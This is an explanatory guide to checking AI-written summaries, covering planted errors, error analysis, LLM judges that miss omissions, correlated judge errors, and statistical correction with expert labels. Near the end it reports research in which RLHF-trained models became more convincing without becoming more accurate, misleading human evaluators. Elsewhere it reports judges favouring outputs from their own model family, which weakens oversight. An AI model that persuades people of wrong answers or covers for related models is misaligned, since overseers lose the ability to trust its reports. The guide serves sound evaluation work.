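Spot-checks usually include too few real errors to measure a catch rate. If 5% of summaries are wrong, 200 checks will include about ten errors, and nobody will know about the ones that every checker missed. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) had this problem when testing an automatic scanner for flaws in AI tests. The researchers had people review extra cases that the scanner had flagged, but they still struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates of the scanner's catch rate were imprecise.

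Planting errors avoids the problem. *SUMMEDITS* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do this that was developed for testing language models but should work for people too. An annotator first confirms that a summary is accurate. A model then makes many small edits to it, some harmless and some that introduce errors, such as changing "limited" training data to "abundant". The same annotator decides which edits introduced errors and discards the borderline ones. Other annotators agreed closely with these decisions (about 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement).

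A team should plant the kinds of error it fears most, including omissions, made by deleting an important sentence. It should mix the altered summaries with correct ones and calculate a catch rate for each kind of error. About 100 planted errors of one kind would be ideal. If a checker caught 27 of them, the catch rate would probably be between 19% and 36%, a much narrower range than 22 errors would give. The team must keep the altered summaries out of the real records, and should tell checkers that some summaries have planted errors without saying which.

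Even an obvious planted error can show whether people are checking carefully. *Real-World Summarization* had 30 people judge each summary and showed every participant one example with a very prominent invented claim. Excluding everyone who missed it left only 19 to 22 judgements per summary. The participants were not experts, but the result shows that some people fill in a checking form without really checking.

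Planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than real ones, and people who know that errors have been planted may read more carefully than usual, so the catch rate is approximate. Using it is still much better than assuming that people catch every error.

### Sort the failures and fix their causes

An error rate does not show what to fix. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, recommend that a domain expert write free-form notes on what is wrong with each output, group similar notes into kinds of failure, and count each kind. When one mistake leads to others, they suggest noting the first. In a pipeline, this keeps the team from trying to fix the final report when the error began in the extraction step.

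*How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) advises teams looking for kinds of failure to review about 100 varied examples and to continue for as long as new ones teach them something. An expert should mark at least the first 30 without AI help, because a model's early suggestions can bias the expert's judgement. This advice comes from experience rather than a controlled experiment, and Husain and Shankar sell a course on the subject, but 100 is a reasonable number. A hundred random examples have a 95% chance of including any given kind of failure that affects at least 3% of summaries. Rarer kinds may well be absent even when the last few examples seem to contain nothing new.

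When several failures share a feature, the AUASB suggests finding every item with that feature and checking all of them. If two of the failures came from interpreted interviews, the team should check the other 198 interpreted interviews. It should also write down what it learned about the data so that the next analyst and model can use it.

After fixing the tool, the team needs a new random sample. The fixes targeted the errors in the old sample, so a good score on those summaries would show little about others. The team should also plant new errors, because the errors that remain after a round of fixes are usually harder to see.

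### Is expert time too expensive?

Experts are often the busiest people in an organisation, and reading a source properly can take an hour. But the sample does not need to grow with the number of summaries, so checking takes up a smaller share of the time saved as a tool produces more of them. If the Home Office tool had produced 20,000 summaries and each saved 23 minutes, it would have saved about 7,700 hours. Sixty checks at 90 minutes each take 90 hours, or just over 1% of that. For a one-off project with 80 interviews, the time checking takes is a much stronger objection, and the expert might as well read the interviews.

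There are several ways to use less of the expert's time:

- Other staff can check totals, dates and names against the source, and leave questions of meaning and importance to the expert.
- The team can stop early if the results are bad. At a true error rate of 5%, four or more failures in the first ten checks would happen only about once in a thousand times. It shouldn't stop early because the results look good, since ten clean checks prove very little.
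- The checking screen can show the summary beside its source, with links from each statement to the relevant passage. The expert still has to read the rest of the source to find omissions.
- *AI Evals* suggests having an expert think aloud while reviewing a few examples. An hour of this can teach other reviewers what to look for.

Checking 60 summaries carefully is also better than checking 200 carelessly. At a 5% error rate, a reviewer who catches 82% of errors has a 92% chance of finding at least one in 60 summaries. A reviewer who catches only 20% has an 87% chance of finding one in 200, and will underestimate the error rate by a factor of five.

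Sampling becomes impractical when even very rare errors are unacceptable. To show that fewer than one summary in 1,000 contains a dangerous mistake, a team would need to check about 3,000 summaries without finding one if the checker never misses a mistake, or about 11,000 if the checker catches only 6 in 22. Few organisations could check that many, so it would be better to have an expert check every summary on which a dangerous decision depends, or to have people make those decisions from the source.

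## Can another model do the checking?

A second model can catch many of the unsupported statements in AI summaries, and it can check every summary instead of a sample. It is much worse at detecting omissions, and it usually can't detect errors in the source itself. A team also needs experts to judge some of the summaries to find out how good the automatic checker is.

### Checking one claim at a time

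In a common kind of automatic check, a model splits the summary into single claims, a model compares each claim with the source, and a program adds up the verdicts. In the earlier interview, the customer is cancelling in June. Suppose a model summarises that interview as "The customer uses the app daily but will cancel in July because it no longer connects to their bank." This contains four claims: the daily use, the plan to cancel, the date and the reason. The interview supports all of them except the date, so the summary scores 75%, and the user can see what to correct.

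A summary that says only "The customer uses the app daily" would score 100%. The check tests only the claims in the summary, so it would not detect that the cancellation is missing.

*RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) used this method on plain-language summaries of medical research. A model sorted the claims into those that restated the research abstract and those that added background. GPT-5.2 then compared the restatements with the abstract, and the background with five passages from PubMed, a database of medical research. Each claim scored 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. In summaries that GPT-5.2 itself wrote for a general reader, the restatements averaged 0.98 and the background 0.64. Five passages can easily fail to mention something true, so the background score doesn't mean that a third of the background was false.

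Splitting a summary into claims can also remove context that the checker needs. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested detectors on four sets of summaries, both claim by claim and as whole summaries. Of seven small models trained to detect errors, four were more accurate on average with single claims and three with whole summaries. GPT-4o was also more accurate with whole summaries, at about 77% compared with 73%, although its instructions differed between the two tests. Checking single claims is still useful with a strong model, because a verdict on a whole summary doesn't show which sentence to fix.

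### How many unsupported statements do the checkers find?

In 2024, automatic checkers did little better than guessing on difficult summaries. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) collected summaries by ten models and kept the articles whose summaries five popular detectors disagreed about most. Human annotators then marked the unsupported passages in 660 summaries. The best detector, GPT-4 Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 58%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad summaries that a detector flags and the share of good ones that it passes, so guessing scores 50%.

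This result is weak evidence about ordinary summaries, because Bao and colleagues deliberately left out the easy cases. Some of the detectors they tested had also helped to choose the summaries, which made low scores for those detectors more likely. People found the task hard too. Most of the annotators were experts in detecting such errors, yet their agreement before discussion was sometimes no better than chance.

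Tamber and colleagues used FaithBench again in 2025, and their best unaided judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 69%. Part of the improvement over the earlier study came from leaving out summaries that the annotators had found ambiguous. GPT-4o, given similar instructions in both studies, rose from 56% to 63% with no change in model generation.

The judge's accuracy rose to 84% when it was also given nine other summaries of the same article in which people had marked the errors. It flagged 322 of 396 bad summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 good ones. This is a good way to compare many models on a fixed set of articles, but it doesn't help a company that summarises each interview once, because nobody has marked the errors in nine other summaries of that interview.

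More recent detectors still struggle with these summaries. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) measured how well seven detectors picked out sentences with errors, using the F1 score. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector catches most errors and most of its flags are right. On FaithBench, GPT-5-mini scored 0.49 and the trained detectors scored between 0.33 and 0.39. GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, so the best current models would probably do better.

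Trained detectors can do very well on familiar material and poorly on other material. One that scored 0.85 on summaries like those in its training data scored 0.35 on FaithBench. Another was trained on examples, 96% of which contained errors, and it flagged far too much when errors were rare. However, *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its small trained detector beat GPT-5.2 and o3 across 12 tasks. Both results could be right, since a detector's score depends so much on the documents. A team therefore has to test a detector on its own summaries before trusting it.

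Checkers score higher on ordinary news. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* that GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched 86% to 89% of the human labels on two older sets of news summaries. But only 18% of the summaries in the larger set were bad, so a checker that approved everything would have matched 82% of the labels there.

Small error rates also add up over a summary. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), the most accurate judge disagreed with a human checker on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the material. If the disagreements fell independently, a five-sentence summary would have a 41% to 53% chance of containing at least one. Stronger judges exist but may cost too much to run on every summary. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), Claude Opus 5 agreed most closely with human annotators, giving the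 same faithfulness score in 70% of held-out cases, but the researchers used the cheaper Kimi K3 for the full experiment.

### When counting words works

*Real-World Summarization*, the study of hotel highlights in which paid workers marked many correct passages as errors, also tested automatic checks. One of the simplest counts how many words in the highlight also appear in the hotel's description. On 120 highlights, this count had a correlation of 0.63 with the share of people who saw no error, where 1 would be a perfect match. In the main comparison, only one trained method did better, at 0.67. An older version of the same method scored 0.08.

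Counting words works here because highlights are short and stay close to the description. If a highlight for a hotel in Dubai mentions views of the Hudson River, the words "Hudson" and "River" won't be in the description. But the method can't detect that "no pool" has become "pool", and it would pass the survey summary that turned 60% of respondents into 60% of customers.

Among the LLM judges in the study, GPT-4o marked far more errors than people did, often for nonsensical reasons, while o3-mini marked very few but was usually right about them. These models are out of date, and the researchers scored them against the paid workers' unreliable markings, so the study is better evidence for trying a cheap method first than for ruling out LLM judges.

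### Why omissions are harder

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measures how well judges detect omissions, using pairs of clinical notes. One note in each pair was correct, and the other lacked one fact from the consultation or had one fact added or altered. A judge got the pair right if it gave the flawed note the lower score, and ties counted as half.

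Eight versions of a judge model got 79% to 94% of the pairs right when the flaw was an addition or alteration, but 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would get 50%. Telling the judge to look for missing information, asking it eight times and rewording the instructions all made little difference. Fox and colleagues argue that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing specific to check.

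The proposed remedy is to have a model first list the facts in the transcript, then check whether each one is in the note. This resembles the advice for human experts to list what matters before opening the summary. The table shows how the methods performed when given one note at a time, as they would be in a hospital.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Correct notes that it flagged |
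|---|---|---|
| Score the whole note, average of eight attempts | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Pass or fail the whole note, eight attempts | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| List the facts, then check each one separately | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check the facts in a single request | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The last two methods are much better, but they still miss most of the omissions. The single request also needs a model that can reason before it answers. Without that reasoning, a model given the same instructions got only 55% of the omission pairs right. Both methods fail when the missing fact still appears elsewhere in the note. For example, a note may omit an examination finding from the section where the next doctor will look for it but mention it in the diagnosis.

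Composo, the company behind the study, uses judges of this kind in its own evaluations, so the poor results for standard judges aren't obviously self-serving, though the results for its own remedy could be. Most of the tests used one model family. A Gemini judge did somewhat better on single notes but had the same weakness in detecting omissions.

People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught a quarter to a third of the planted errors and about the same share of omissions. Both rates are poor, and the task was different, but the result suggests that experts add most by looking for omissions, where automatic judges are weakest.

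*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) describes another method, which changes the source instead of searching the summary. For example, the software might change "I'm cancelling in June" to "I'm renewing in June" in the transcript, then recalculate the probability the model assigns to the summary. That probability should fall sharply if the summary mentions the cancellation and barely change if it doesn't. The method became much less reliable when the source was reworded without changing its meaning, and somebody still has to choose which facts to test.

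### High agreement can hide missed errors

Developers often justify an LLM judge by how often it agrees with people. In Chan and colleagues' study, three medical annotators checked 77 claims, and the judge agreed with the majority on 90.9% of them. The annotators agreed with each other about as often (86% to 90%).

Chan and colleagues' judge scored 90.9% on 77 claims, but a judge that approved every claim would get the same score if 70 of them were sound. They don't report what share of the unsound claims the judge caught, so the score doesn't rule out that it approved everything.

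A model judge can agree with people on nearly every text and still miss most of the errors. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge called all 105 descriptions written by recent models faithful. The researchers agreed on 102, and the judge had missed the only three inaccurate ones. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with people on 96% of 130 short texts and GPT-5 on 94%, but of the eight texts that people had not approved, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught six and GPT-5 caught one. Neither study involved ordinary summaries, but wherever errors are rare, missing them barely lowers the agreement rate.

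Low agreement can also come from an unclear question. Chan and colleagues also asked the judge whether summaries reinforced biased ideas about protected groups, and it agreed with the majority of four annotators on only 60% of summaries. Some pairs of annotators agreed on just 40%. When experts disagree that much, the team needs to define the question better before it can evaluate the judge.

### Faults in the source

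A judge model given only the source can check whether a summary matches it, but not whether the summary is true. In the billing example, it would accept the inflated complaint count because the ticket table contains the same number.

A judge's general knowledge can even mislead it. Bao and colleagues give the example of a passage that says water has a smell. A summary that calls water odourless is true but unfaithful to the passage, and a judge that relied on what it had learned in training might approve it. This matters for private records, where the surprising statement is often the one the reader most needs to see.

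### Do judges share the writer's mistakes?

Two papers give reasons not to check a summary with the model that wrote it or a closely related one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same developer or had the same underlying design. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes "family bias", in which a model used to judge answers is overconfident about those from models in its own family.

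Choosing a judge from another company may help less than people hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found that more accurate models share more mistakes, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models as judges of which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote of the three would have been right about 98% of the time. The vote was actually right 93% of the time, so adding two judges barely improved accuracy. Leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did.

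The leading models shared far fewer errors with small open models, but the small models were much less accurate, and a vote that included them did not beat the three leading models on that test. Small models might be more useful for choosing which summaries to send to an expert, because when a strong judge and a weak one disagree, they have at least not made the same mistake.

None of these experiments measured how often a judge misses errors in summaries by models from its own family. A team could test this by having two unrelated models summarize the same documents, having an expert mark the errors, and comparing how many each model catches in its own summaries and in the other's. This matters for interpreting Huang and Lane's study, in which GPT-5-mini missed a quarter of the passages that people had marked as errors. GPT-5.4, from the same company, attributed 64% of those misses to mistakes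 by the human annotators. If GPT-5.4 was right, GPT-5-mini caught about 89% of the real errors instead of 75%, but 75% could be closer to the truth if the two models tend to miss the same errors. Huang and Lane treat GPT-5.4's classification as approximate because no expert checked it.

### Correcting a judge with expert labels

A team can use an imperfect judge to estimate an error rate if experts check a random sample of the same summaries. This method is called prediction-powered inference. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains the idea: accept that the judge is biased, measure the bias on the experts' sample, and subtract it. The formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) amounts to this:

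corrected error rate = judge's rate on all summaries + (experts' rate − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose a judge reads 10,000 summaries and marks 1,200 of them wrong, or 12%. Experts check 200 at random, with these results:

| | Experts say wrong | Experts say right |
|---|---|---|
| Judge says wrong | 18 | 4 |
| Judge says right | 12 | 166 |

In the sample, the experts find 30 wrong summaries (15%) and the judge marks 22 as wrong (11%). The judge's rate is 4 percentage points too low, so adding 4 points to its 12% rate for all the summaries gives a corrected rate of 16%.

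The judge's verdicts also make the estimate more precise. The experts' sample alone gives a 95% interval of about 10% to 20%. The corrected estimate has an interval of about 12% to 20%. Getting an interval that narrow from experts alone would take around 320 checks instead of 200. The judge's own figure of 12% would have the narrowest interval, from 11.4% to 12.6%, but the true rate is probably outside it.

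A judge that approved every summary would do no harm here. It would flag nothing, either overall or in the sample, so the formula would return the experts' 15%. A judge that flagged summaries at random would add noise. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a refinement that gives the judge less weight when its verdicts aren't useful. It also warns that the method can do worse than the experts' labels alone when there are very few, and its software requires at least 15 labels. That is a bare minimum, since a sample of 15 might easily contain no wrong summaries.

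The sample that experts check must come from the same batch of summaries. If a team measures the judge's bias on short interviews and applies it to long ones, the correction may be wrong. Lee and colleagues' method, which uses the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate, can still work on a batch with more errors, as long as those two rates stay the same.

Neither method shows which summaries are wrong. In the example, the experts found errors in 12 of the 178 summaries the judge had approved. At that rate, about 600 of the 8,800 approved summaries are wrong, and the judge's approval doesn't distinguish them from the rest. The correction also assumes the experts are always right, so it can't reveal errors they also miss.

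### Models that help people check

A model can also point out possible errors and leave the decision to a person. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to write critiques of summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. The critiques helped people find both ordinary errors and flaws in summaries that people had written to mislead.

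Later results are more mixed. In the study of Reddit stories, the freelancers who saw GPT-4's suggestions found the largest number of unfaithful summaries but also raised many false alarms. A critique has to be specific enough for the reader to check it.

People may also defer to a critique because it sounds convincing. Atasoy and colleagues had two people review cases where the models disagreed with the original human labels. When both models gave the same answer and it differed from the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 71% of cases in one dataset and 87% in the other. The models may well have been right, since older datasets contain many labelling mistakes. But the reviewers knew which verdicts were the models' and could see the models' reasons, and no comparison group reviewed the cases without those reasons.

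*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training models to produce answers people would approve made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. When other people had a few minutes to judge the answers, they accepted wrong ones more often than before the training, by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 points on programming problems. The models are old, but the preference training that Zahraei and colleagues studied in 2026 also left more silent errors in summaries. Developers who train a model to write critiques should therefore reward it for finding errors that experts confirm, because rewarding it for persuading readers could make its critiques more convincing but no more accurate.

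### Links to the source

Many tools attach a link to each statement in a summary so the reader can open the source passage. Such links would have helped the Home Office's caseworkers, who had to search long transcripts themselves. They might also have prevented some of the paid workers' false alarms in the hotel study.

A link saves the reader from searching, but the reader still has to judge whether the passage supports the statement. The pipeline that listed "muscle aches" as a patient's symptom could have linked to the right line of the transcript, where the doctor asked about them. Links also can't show what the summary left out. A tool could help by shading every linked passage in the source, so the reader can check the unshaded parts for anything important.

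Most people don't seem to follow links when they have little at stake. In 2025, the Pew Research Center studied American adults' browsing and found that they clicked a link inside an AI summary in only 1% of visits to pages with such a summary (*Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*). A doctor or caseworker has more reason to check than someone looking up a recipe, so the figure for professional tools could be much higher. A company can use its own logs to measure how often readers open the links and whether they open them more often for statements that turn out to be wrong.
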